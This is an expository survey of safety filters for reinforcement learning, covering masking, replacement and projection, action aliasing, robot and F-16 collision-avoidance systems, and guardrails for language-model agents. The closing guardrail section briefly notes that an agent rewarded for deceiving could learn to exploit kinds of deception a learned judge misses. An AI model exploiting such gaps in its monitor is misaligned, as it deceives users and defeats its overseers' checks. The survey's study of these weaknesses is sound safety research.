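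*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of replacement. One draws a permitted action at random, with equal probabilities, and the other calls a fallback policy. The random draw requires computing the whole permitted set, so the fallback is the only option when that takes too long. Projection returns the permitted action closest to the proposed one. This requires a measure of distance, which exists for forces and speeds but may not exist for a list of unrelated actions.

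After a substitution, the designer has to decide which action gets the reward. Suppose the car at d = 3 and v = 2 proposes to accelerate, the filter sends "hold" instead, and the car earns a reward r. The record can take several forms:

| What the program records | Effect on a learner that keeps a score for each action |
|---|---|
| Hold earned r | The score for accelerating never changes |
| Accelerate earned r | Accelerating ends up with the same score as holding |
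| Both earned r | The same, and the score for holding improves too |
| Hold earned r, and accelerate earned a penalty | The learner comes to avoid accelerating |

Under the first option, if accelerating happens to start with the highest score, it may keep that score, and the learner will go on proposing it. The car then holds its speed in this state, and the learner tries braking only when it explores at random. Alshiekh and colleagues always credit the executed action, and describe both the third and fourth options for the refused action.

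Policy-gradient methods, such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), need more care. They raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and their calculation assumes that the policy sampled the recorded action. This assumption fails if only the substitute action is recorded.

### Masks for continuous actions

When there are only a few actions, a program can mask the forbidden ones by setting their probabilities to zero. A motor has infinitely many possible commands, so masking them requires a different method. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) describes three masks for permitted sets that are convex, meaning the straight line between any two permitted actions stays inside the set.

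The ray mask shrinks the full range of actions to fit the permitted set. It moves the learner's choice a along a straight line towards the centre c of the permitted set:

a′ = c + (ρ_C / ρ_A) · (a − c)

Here ρ_C is the distance from c to the edge of the permitted set in the direction of a, and ρ_A is the distance from c to the edge of the full range in the same direction. Suppose commands range from −5 to 5 and the permitted ones from −1 to 1. The mask divides every choice by 5, so 5 becomes 1, 2 becomes 0.4 and 0.5 becomes 0.1. Unlike a perfect filter, it also changes choices that were already permitted. The learner can still reach every permitted command, though, and different choices always become different commands. Stolz and colleagues prove that the usual policy-gradient update remains correct if the program records each choice before the mask shrinks it.

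The generator mask works for zonotopes, which are shapes built by adding line segments together, such as a hexagon made from three segments. The policy outputs a number from −1 to 1 for each segment. The mask multiplies each segment by its number and adds the results to the zonotope's centre to get the action. Different outputs can produce the same action, so this mask needs its own update formula. The number of segments must also be the same in every state, because the network's output has a fixed size.

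The distributional mask is the closest to ordinary masking. It cuts off the part of the policy's probability distribution that lies outside the permitted set and rescales the rest. No simple formula exists for drawing an action from the rescaled distribution, so the program takes a random walk of N³ steps inside the set, where N is the number of action dimensions. The exact update also depends on how much probability the mask cuts off, which is hard to differentiate, so Stolz and colleagues leave this term out and use an approximate update.

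Stolz and colleagues tested the masks with PPO on four simulated tasks: a point robot avoiding an obstacle, quadrotors in two and three dimensions, and a walking robot. The walking robot's permitted actions were those within a limit on its power supply, while the other three tasks permitted only safe actions. PPO learned faster and reached higher final rewards with each of the three masks than without one. They also cite earlier tests on strategy games, in which masking trained agents more efficiently than penalising useless actions did, and scaled better with the number of actions.

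### Action aliasing

Projection can turn different proposed actions into the same permitted action. If the permitted commands range from −1 to 1, proposals of 2 and 5 both become 1, so they lead to the same next state and earn the same reward. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing.

Suppose the reward for a command x is −(x − 0.5)², so the best command is 0.5. The slope in the table is the change in reward for a small increase in the proposal. A negative slope means that a lower proposal would increase the reward.

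| Proposal | Command carried out | Reward | Slope without a filter | Slope with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | −0.25 | −9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.25 | −3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.09 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

With projection, the slope is zero for every proposal above 1, so a learner that follows the slope does not move from 5 to 2, or from 2 to 1. It never reaches the commands from which following the slope would take it to 0.5.

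Randomness in the policy helps if the proposals are close enough to the permitted set. If proposals are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, about 16% fall below 1, and the learner can discover that these earn more. With a mean of 5, only about 3 in 100,000 fall below 1.

If an action has several dimensions, the learning signal disappears only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the permitted set. A policy that sets a quadrotor's two thrusts, for example, can still learn to move its action along the edge. But at a corner, a region of proposed actions maps to the same permitted action, and the policy may receive no signal in any direction.

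### Projection in the environment or in the policy

Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. The designer can place the projection in either of two positions:

- **In the environment.** The critic scores the actor's original proposals and has to learn from data that 2 and 5 have the same effect.
- **In the policy.** The projection is the actor's last layer. The critic scores only permitted actions, and the program calculates how the projected action responds to a change in the proposal.

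Markgraf and colleagues prove that both positions allow the same best value, but learning may not go equally well in both. For algorithms with a stochastic policy and a critic that scores states rather than actions, such as A2C, they prove that every update is identical in both positions.

For deterministic policies, it matters whether the projection is in the policy or the environment. If it is in the policy, changing a proposal above 1 has exactly zero effect on the projected action, so the learning signal always disappears. If it is in the environment, a perfect critic would also give all proposals above 1 the same value, but a trained critic is only approximate. Its estimates may happen to rise as the proposal moves from 5 towards 1, and this error can help the actor.

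There are three remedies, all based on the squared distance between the proposed action and the permitted one, multiplied by a weight w:

- **Reward penalty.** With the projection in the environment, the program subtracts this amount from the reward.
- **Extra loss.** With the projection in the policy, the program adds the amount directly to the quantity that the actor's training minimises.
- **Penalty critic.** Also with the projection in the policy, a second critic learns to predict the total of all future penalties, and the actor tries to keep this total low.

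With w = 1, the penalty is 1 for a proposal of 2 and 16 for a proposal of 5, so it again moves the learner towards 1. But its effect weakens near the edge of the permitted set. With a step size of 0.25, a proposal of 2 moves to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125, and never passes 1. Markgraf and colleagues designed the penalty critic partly to overcome this, and in their illustration it brings the policy inside the permitted set.

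They compared the methods on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, balancing a quadrotor in a vertical plane, steering a point robot past three obstacles, and running a building's battery and heat pump. They trained each method seven times and tested each run on ten episodes. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy, and values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result with the best of four weights.

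| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, extra loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Point robot | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Battery and heat pump | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Within each row, all methods have the same permitted sets and the same best achievable return, so the differences come from learning, not from the safety requirement. Without a remedy, projection in the policy did much worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several runs never converged. The extra loss and the penalty critic closed this gap. On every task, at least one of them matched or beat the version with the reward penalty in statistical tests.

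The better remedy depended on where the best action lies in the permitted set. In the balancing task, the best action is usually well inside the set, and the penalty critic did better. The point robot's shortest path runs close to the obstacles, so its best action is often on the edge of the set, and the simpler extra loss was enough.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the remedies, because each had four weights to choose from, while the plain methods had only one version. Results also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 20 for the point robot. Training with projection in the policy took 3.5 to 12.5 times as long.

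A badly chosen penalty can do more harm than aliasing. With the largest weight, the reward penalty stopped the pendulum's policy from ever triggering the filter, but it also lowered the return from −11.5 to −45.5. For the point robot trained with A2C, a weight of 1 lowered the return from −19.5 to −50.2 and raised the average number of interventions from 57 to 100. On the pendulum, however, a weight of 0.5 raised A2C's return from −177.1 without a penalty to −24.6.

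### A benchmark of all three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on a pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, using five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the systems safe. Replacement performed best on average and was the easiest to program. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved training further.

Action aliasing may explain the ranking. Projection turns every refused proposal into an action on the edge of the permitted set. Random replacement also samples actions from the interior, where the best action for balancing usually lies. If so, the ranking may not hold for tasks like the point robot's, where the best action is often on the edge.

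### The grid worlds and games of 2017

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues had already shown in experiments that the choice of substitute action matters. In one test, a robot in a 15 × 9 grid had to visit two coloured regions in order, without hitting a wall or another robot that circled the middle. The learner kept a table of scores for its four moves.

In some versions, the learner proposed one move. In others, it ranked three, and the shield carried out the first permitted one. If the shield blocked all three, it carried out the remaining move, and the learner could update four scores after a single step. A learner that proposed only one move could update two scores if the shield blocked that move.

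Only the learner that ranked three moves and received no penalties found the best route. The shielded learners that proposed one move, or received penalties for refused moves, learned worse routes. Ranking lets the learner update more scores per step and influence which substitute the shield chooses, but the test does not separate the effects of these two advantages.

In a second test, on a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs, a shielded learner that ranked three moves learned faster than learners without a shield. An unshielded learner with a large penalty for unsafe moves never reached the same reward as the others.

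The other three experiments compared learning with and without a shield:

| Task | Safety requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driving a car around a block | Never hit a wall | The shielded car learned faster and never crashed. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. |
| *Seaquest*, an Atari game with a submarine | Surface before the oxygen runs out, but not early without having rescued a diver | The shielded agent never broke the rules, and its score was about the same. |
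| The water tank | Never overflow or run dry, and keep each valve setting for three seconds | Both learners found an optimal policy, but the shielded one needed much less time. |

The car's shield was much simpler than its policy. A neural network chose among eight headings based on the car's exact position and direction, while the shield needed only information about which walls were within 60 pixels. In *Seaquest*, the learner received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers directly from the simulator. A shield for a real submarine would need sensors for these quantities.

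Alshiekh and colleagues present the results as learning curves but do not state how many training runs each represents. The differences in learning speed are therefore less certain than the absence of violations, which follows from the proof if the model is correct.

### Masking in MiniGrid

Pranger and Könighofer test in similar worlds but add chance and an adversary. They extended MiniGrid, a popular collection of grid worlds, so that a program can translate each world into a formal model. A second program computes the risk of every action once, before training. During training, a version of PPO that accepts masks chooses only among actions whose risk is below a threshold.

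In the first world, the agent crosses slippery ground next to lava and slips north or south with probability 0.1. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer compared shielded training at thresholds of 1% and 0.1% with unshielded training, averaging five runs for each. With either threshold, the agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training.

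The few falls with a shield happen because a series of permitted moves can have a higher total risk than the threshold for a single move, as with Heck and colleagues' shortcuts. They are not due to a fault in the program.

In the second world, the agent must reach its goal without being caught by a patrolling adversary. The shield had a threshold of zero and assumed that the adversary could make any move. The shielded agent learned quickly and avoided capture consistently. The unshielded agent earned little reward, and the number of captures rose steadily.

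The comparison shows how much a shield can help a learner, but the two agents did not start with the same knowledge. The program built the shield from the world's definition, including the probability of slipping, while the unshielded agent had to learn the dangers by trial and error. Pranger and Könighofer's method also stores every state separately, which limits it to small worlds.

### Two filters in Safety Gymnasium

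Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on continuous tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. A two-wheeled car receives 40 or 72 sensor readings and sets the torque of each wheel. In the Goal task, it drives to a fixed point without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it gets more reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall, and it must not cross the wall.

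Neither filter was the perfect one that the theorem assumes, because no method can compute the largest safe set exactly for so many dimensions. Oh and colleagues first trained a fallback policy and a safety value function in simulation, and used them in two ways:

- The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allows the action if the car almost comes to a stop without a failure. A stopped car is safe, so every action that passes this test is safe in the simulator.
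- The value filter compares the learned safety value with a threshold. This is faster than a simulation, but the learned value can be wrong.

The task policies were trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous actions. The comparison included SAC without a filter, where a violation ended the episode, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds. Each run lasted 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

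| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout filter | None | About the same as SAC | Highest, and reached soonest |
| Value filter | Some, but fewer than without a filter | About the same as SAC | About the same as SAC |
| SAC without a filter | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | High | Lower than with the rollout filter |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower, but level with the others after longer training | Very low, and still below the rollout filter after longer training |

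Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter sped up learning on Circle because the task's reward encourages the car to go fast near a wall. Without a filter, the car wastes many episodes on crashes. In the Goal task, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway, so there are fewer crashes for a filter to prevent.

The violation counts cover only the training of the task policies. They leave out any failures while training the fallback policy, which took another 2 million steps, at least 13 times as many as a run for either task. Leaving these failures out is acceptable in a simulator, but not if a robot has to learn its fallback policy on the real machine.

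The rollout filter also had the advantage of predicting each action's result with the same simulator that then carried out the action. No machine has this advantage outside a simulator. On a real car, an error in the predicted tyre grip could let an unsafe action pass the test.

### Removing useless actions as well

A designer can also speed up learning by removing actions that are safe but useless for the task. In *Safety through Permissibility*, Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) call an action permissible unless it is known to be incompatible with an optimal result. Their shield allows only actions that are both safe and permissible.

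The designer writes the rules by hand, and they can be very short. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the cart may not move in the opposite direction to the pole's lean once the lean exceeds 3 degrees. In a driving simulator, a car more than halfway from the centre of the road to its edge may not steer further outwards. In FlappyBird, where a bird flies through gaps between pipes, the bird must flap below the gap and must not flap above it. When the shield blocks an action, the reward is credited to the substitute action.

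The shielded learner solved CartPole in 200 episodes, while the same algorithm without a shield had not converged after 500. It learned to keep the car on the road in 40 episodes, which the unshielded learner struggled to do at all. In FlappyBird, it needed 1,550 episodes instead of 1,750, which saved more than 20 hours of computing.

It also outperformed two other shields, one built with Alshiekh and colleagues' method and one that simulated each action's consequences. Politowicz and colleagues partly blame the first shield's poor results on crediting the reward to the refused action. But the shields differed in which actions they allowed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the crediting rule. The researchers also stopped each learning curve at its highest point, so the results don't show whether the policies would have kept performing well with more training.

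These rules are weaker than the safety controllers defined earlier. Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their shield guarantees safety for only one step. The rule does not slow a car down before it nears the edge of the road, so by then the car may be moving too fast for steering inwards to keep it on the road.

Removing useless actions also ties the shield to one task. A car never needs to steer towards the edge of the road to keep to its lane, so a shield written for lane keeping would remove that action. The same shield would then prevent the car from pulling over, even though stopping at the roadside is safe. Someone has to check the rules again for each new task, because the learner cannot discover the value of an action it never gets to try.

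Politowicz and colleagues tested their shield on only one task, and Oh and colleagues used a different safety margin and threshold for each of their two tasks. Neither set of experiments therefore establishes how well a purely safety-based filter transfers between tasks.

### Long-run cost and slow learning

In *Seaquest*, the water tank and Safety Gymnasium, shielded learners earned returns about as high as unshielded ones or higher, which is consistent with the theorem that filtering does not reduce long-run return. But the theorem compares a filtered learner with the best safe policy, and an unfiltered learner that is still improving may be far from that policy. A filtered learner could therefore match unfiltered SAC even if the filter excluded the best safe behaviour.

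A stricter test would use a task whose best safe policy is known. The 15 × 9 grid is close to such a task, and most of the shielded learners fell short of the best route there. With a fixed rule for choosing substitute actions and enough exploration, all of them would eventually find it, so the shortfall reflects limited training. Markgraf and colleagues' results for continuous actions are consistent with this. On the quadrotor task, moving the projection from the environment into the policy lowered the average return from −49.4 to −66.3, although the permitted actions stayed the same.

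Neither result contradicts the theorem, but both matter when training is limited. If a filtered policy performs badly, the designer should try another way of applying the permitted sets, such as masking or a modest penalty, before concluding that safety is the cause. Enlarging the sets would help only if they already exclude useful safe actions.

Small simulated tasks leave out several drawbacks of filtering. Most of their reward functions do not measure the wear and discomfort that chattering causes. The simulators also supply exact states and respond without delay.

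The tests were also short. Across five runs, the rollout filter controlled the car in the Goal task for 500,000 steps. For a machine that chooses ten actions a second, this is about 14 hours of operation, so the absence of violations is weak evidence about dangers that arise once a year.

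## Filters added to existing systems: robots, aircraft and language models

Outside a simulator, a filter has to handle noisy sensors, delays and often a task policy that someone else has already built. Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, say that their filter for robots works with any policy, and Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, say the same of their filter for language models.

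The claim has a sound basis, because a proof about a permitted set holds no matter what action is proposed. The filter keeps a delivery robot from crashing even if an attacker replaces the network that steers it with one that aims for walls. It would also prevent crashes caused by a software bug, a badly trained network or a careless human operator. But the filter doesn't ensure that the robot completes its task. The attacker's network can still park the robot forever or take the parcel to the wrong address, since neither causes a crash.

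### What the guarantee requires

The filter needs the current state, or at least a set of states certain to contain it. Miller and colleagues describe systems that allow for measurement error by computing all the states the machine could reach from anywhere in that set.

The model must cover everything the machine can do, including what its fallback policy can do. An existing system's fallback is often weaker than the best possible one, so the filter has to intervene before the system leaves the states from which its own fallback can recover. Miller and colleagues show that this rule is safe but can forbid harmless actions.

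The filter must also finish its calculation before the next command is due. If a robot receives 50 commands a second, the filter and the task policy share 20 milliseconds for each decision. If the filter misses a deadline, the robot needs a default command, and the safety proof has to cover that command too.

Finally, every command must pass through the filter. If a maintenance program can drive the motors directly, the proof doesn't apply to its commands. To protect against a tampered policy, the system must also prevent the policy from changing the sensor readings or the filter's settings or code.

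### An early test on a soft robot

Sue and colleagues trained a safety critic with Q-learning, so their permitted sets are learned rather than proved safe. When an action doesn't score above the threshold, the filter replaces it with one chosen by the critic's own policy.

To keep discounting from hiding distant failures, they use a penalty that grows with the time t at which the failure happens:

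−1 / (γᵗ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.99, the rewards for safe steps total at most 100, while the penalty is at least 100 even after discounting. In theory, an action's score is therefore negative if failure has become unavoidable and positive otherwise, so the right threshold is 0.

In one simulation, a car had to reach a corner of a 4 m square without entering a circle of radius 1 m at its centre. The unfiltered task policy stayed safe in 1.7% of episodes. With the filter, it was safe in all of them, but its average return fell from 46.4 to 7.1. Two other methods that never failed had even lower average returns, 2.8 and −2.1.

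That task policy had trained alongside the filter, on shared data. Sue and colleagues then attached the same filter to four policies that had not trained with it. Three, including one that acted at random, never failed. The fourth, trained with PPO, failed in 1.2% of episodes, which they attribute to randomness in the policy and in the substitute actions. A sound filter would have prevented failures despite this randomness, so the learned filter must have contained errors. Perhaps the random policy never failed because it rarely reached the states where those errors mattered.

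The hardware test used a silicone limb that bends when electric current heats metal coils inside it. The coils cool only passively, so a controller can't quickly undo a movement. The limb had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical while a fixed 33-second sequence of commands directed it past that limit. Sue and colleagues trained the filter in a simulator built from recorded movements, but the simulator's predictions had a typical error of about 15 degrees, half the 30-degree limit.

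Raising the filter's threshold from 0 to 90 kept the real limb within the limit despite the poor model, but it also made the filter very conservative. Nobody could have calculated the value 90 in advance, so a new limb would need its own tests.

### Chattering and deadlock

Sue and colleagues warn that a filter can cause deadlock when the task and the safety requirement conflict. Suppose a robot's goal lies behind a protected area, and its policy has learned to drive straight ahead. At the edge of the area, the filter blocks it. If the filter returns the nearest permitted action, the robot may stop there permanently. If the filter instead calls a fallback policy that reverses a little, driving forward becomes permitted again, and the robot chatters, moving forward and back forever.

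In both cases the robot is safe and the filter works as designed, but only a policy trained with the filter would have had a reason to learn another route.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measured how much this matters using a game in which two four-legged robots on a 5.2 × 3 m field try to reach each other's end line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends.

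Wu and colleagues first trained a filter against a simulated opponent that tried to make the robot fail. With this filter in place, they then trained a task policy against a changing pool of opponents. They also trained four other policies without the filter, using standard methods that discourage or limit violations, and tested each of these four both alone and with the same filter added after training.

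Each table entry gives the percentage of games won, followed by the percentage without a safety violation.

| Training method | Symmetric game, no filter | Symmetric game, filter added | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the episode at a violation | 56.0, 84.2 | 51.3, 87.6 | 68.1, 69.7 | 46.0, 69.1 |
| Penalty in the reward | 52.8, 75.9 | 53.5, 89.2 | 51.4, 68.9 | 41.6, 76.6 |
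| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6, 65.3 | 40.5, 84.3 | 22.3, 46.9 | 30.6, 71.4 |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2, 69.1 | 44.6, 91.5 | 63.0, 67.6 | 49.5, 75.7 |
| Trained with the filter | – | 76.5, 90.0 | – | 77.5, 87.9 |

In the symmetric game, adding the filter made all four policies safer but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the attack and defence game, it lowered three of the four win rates. The win rate of the policy trained by ending episodes fell by 22 points, and the policy was no safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies repeatedly propose unsafe actions in some states, so the filter keeps interrupting them. The policy that had trained with the filter won far more often, although all the filtered policies used the same filter.

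The permitted sets were learned, and violations still occurred in 10% to 12% of that policy's games. Assuming a perfect filter, Wu and colleagues also extend Oh and colleagues' result to two-player games. They prove that if both players have found their best strategies in the filtered game, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy. The theorem doesn't cover reckless opponents, but the tests included some. Against the policy trained with the filter, the strongest opponent's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than its loss rate, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other policies.

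Wu and colleagues also tested a real robot against a person, with ten rounds in each role. As attacker, the policy trained with the filter scored in seven rounds and stayed safe in eight. The next best policy scored in five and stayed safe in six. As defender, the policy trained with the filter defended successfully in seven rounds and stayed safe in nine, compared with six and eight. These differences are small for ten rounds. The other policies ran without a filter, so the test can't separate the benefit of having a filter from the benefit of training with one.

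A safety rate means little on its own. For example, another policy, trained with constrained policy optimization, had no violations in ten rounds as defender, but it wandered across the field and never stopped the attacker.

### A humanoid with 29 joints

A filter that searches for the nearest safe action becomes slow when a robot has many joints. In *FAITH* (2026), Zhang, Singh and colleagues train a neural network to output the corrected action directly. Its training minimises

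‖b − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, b) + δ)

where a is the proposed action and b is the corrected one. Q is a learned estimate of the worst harm that will follow, with positive values for violations, and δ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small. The second penalises actions that the critic considers unsafe, and a large λ makes it dominate. In two simpler tasks, a search through 1,025 candidate actions took 18 times as long as the network, and was no safer.

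This formula also works when no action is safe. The second term is then positive for every action, so with a large λ the network chooses an action close to the least harmful one. An ordinary projection is undefined in this case because there is no permitted action to project onto.

The main test used a simulated humanoid that had to follow walking commands without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. Falling didn't count as a failure. The comparison filter corrected the walking commands given to a policy trained without the filter. It used a hand-designed barrier function that treats the robot as a single moving point. Each version ran 4,096 times.

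| Version | Runs without a violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 |
| Hand-designed filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 |
| Hand-designed filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 |
| Learned filter, policy trained with it | 99.95% | 2,365 |

The learned filter failed in two runs. The hand-designed filter, with a gain of 1, failed in 12 and earned about the same return. Adding a filter after training reduced this policy's return by less than 3%, probably because the filter changed the walking command, not the joint movements, and the policy had already learned to follow many different commands.

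In a harder version, the robot received a push at the start of each run. The learned filter had the highest safety rate, 85.5%, but the best hand-designed filter reached 84.5%, a difference about the size of the sampling error. The learned filter's return was about a third lower because the robot often gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a filter could be reused with a new policy in a smaller task, where a simulated car earns reward by driving in a circle between boundaries. A new policy trained with an existing filter earned 18.5, close to the original policy's 19.2, and never failed. A policy that hadn't learned to work with its filter earned 9.0 and failed in 1.6% of runs. The same filter can work with several policies, but each may need to train with it to perform well.

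They also ran the controller on a real humanoid, with boxes in place of a person. The robot regained its balance after a light push and fell away from the boxes after a strong one. They report no failure rates for these demonstrations. The robot's laser scanner updated ten times a second, so the controller used each reading for about five commands. A person walking at 1.5 m/s would move 15 cm between scans, which the filter's safety margin would have to cover.

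Zhang and colleagues say that their learned controller has no formal guarantee. This is normal for model-free reinforcement learning, the method they used. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey by Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, lists no built-in guarantee for this method.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16 fighter has a filter, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), whose task policy is a human pilot. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they become disoriented or faint under high acceleration. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain, according to Air Combat Command. If a crash is imminent, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then returns control to the pilot.

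In effect, the permitted set contains everything the pilot might do that leaves enough room for this pull-up. Engineers checked the system in flight tests. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, describe its three design rules in order of priority:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid collisions with the ground.

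The second and third rules would never conflict in a perfect filter, because it would intervene exactly when it must. In practice, errors in the filter's map, position and predictions force its designers to choose between acting too early and acting too late. Here, the designers gave priority to avoiding unwanted interventions, because pilots can switch the system off and would then lose its protection.

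To find out when a pull-up would be unwelcome, the designers had pilots fly towards terrain and recover at the last moment they found comfortable. The window for a pull-up runs from that moment, when pilots stop regarding it as a nuisance, to the last moment when it can still clear the ground. If the window is 1.5 seconds, say, the system must act within it despite all its errors. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the main reason the pilots trusted the system.

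The Air Force began fitting the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to F-16s in September 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 saves and 13 pilots, and The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports that it saved 12 F-16s and three F-22s.

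These records have no comparison group, because nobody can repeat a flight with the system switched off. They are still good evidence that the system works in real emergencies, since it intervenes only when very little time is left. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early case in which the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep attack dive a split second before impact.

It is less clear whether the software saved the pilots in two other incidents, reported by Popular Science. Both pilots fainted, and the software took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both woke during the pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. The Air Force credits the system with saving them, which is plausible, but one or both might have woken in time without it.

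A count of saves also can't show how many accidents the system has prevented overall. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. Saves could then rise without any fall in deaths. Air Combat Command reported a forecast, based on past accident rates, that the system would save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life. It has already been credited with saving more than 10 pilots, but not more than 14 F-16s. The forecast may have been too low, some of the pilots might have survived anyway, or pilots may be taking more risks. Comparing accidents per flight hour with and without the system would help to separate these explanations.

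The system's drawbacks are harder to assess than its benefits. Lyons and colleagues do not report how many unwanted pull-ups occur in service, so their evidence that these are rare comes from test pilots. The often-quoted figure that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is a design target based on past accidents, not a measurement from service.

### Guardrails for language models

A guardrail for a language model usually classifies the model's output and blocks it if it looks harmful. Pandya and colleagues object that blocking isn't always safe. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to answer causes the crash. They therefore treat the guardrail as a safety filter with a fallback policy, and define its parts as follows:

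| Part | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | A summary of the text and actions the model has recently seen | The text of a shopping page |
| Action | A piece of text that leads to some effect in the world | "Remove this item", which changes the cart |
| Failure | A set of states of the world, with a measure of the distance to it | A cart total above the budget; the distance is the budget minus the total |

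The guardrail learns to predict the smallest distance to failure after each action if the fallback policy then takes over. It allows an action if this prediction is positive and otherwise has the fallback policy write a replacement. Pandya and colleagues trained the guardrail in simulation by fine-tuning a language model with one billion parameters. They give no formal guarantee for the learned set of permitted actions.

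In the driving test, the model read a description of a road with two obstacles and chose to steer left, right or straight ahead. When the fallback policy drove the whole way, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A controller that received the exact state reached the goal in 85.2%. GPT-5, a 2025 model, reached it in 39.5% with minimal reasoning and no training for the task. This result is weak evidence about current models.

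The guardrail allowed 99% of the actions from which its fallback could recover, but also 44% of those from which the fallback could not. With an error rate this high, the guardrail can make an agent safer on average but cannot protect against a hostile agent.

Pandya and colleagues also attached the same guardrail to three language models that had not trained with it. All three reached the goal more often with it than with the other guardrails tested. One of the other guardrails had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash. Even with a good fallback policy added, it hardly helped, because it intervened too late for the car to avoid the obstacle.

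The shopping test was much smaller, with eight starting carts. The model could remove at most five items from a cart to bring it under $50. The guardrail's policy succeeded with seven carts, compared with five for the same small model before training. GPT-4o, a larger model without this training, also succeeded with seven.

In a third test, the guardrail could only advise a driver, played by another language model. Its advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the driver responded only to advice that sounded urgent, failures fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. The guardrail received the correct steering direction from a separate program, so the test measured only the timing and persuasiveness of its advice. The test also shows that the driver can ignore even good advice when a filter doesn't control the actuators.

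All these tests define failure by something a program can measure, such as a distance or a sum of money. Many harms from language models, such as deceiving a user, have no such measure. Pandya and colleagues suggest that designers could specify these harms through written principles or use other AI models as judges.

A learned judge weakens the guarantee because even a perfect filter would avoid only the states that the judge labels as failures. If the judge misses some kinds of deception, the permitted set includes them, and an agent that earns reward by deceiving may learn to use them. An engineer can check a distance sensor against a tape measure and add a margin for its largest error, but there is no comparable way to check a judgement about deception, and its error on new kinds of text has no known limit.

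In the driving test, Pandya and colleagues trained two fallback policies with the same method but different feedback, which gives a rough idea of the feedback's effect. One policy learned from the choices of the controller with the exact state and reached the goal in 81.9% of runs. The other learned from a language model's assessment of whether each action was safe and reached the goal in 44.4%.
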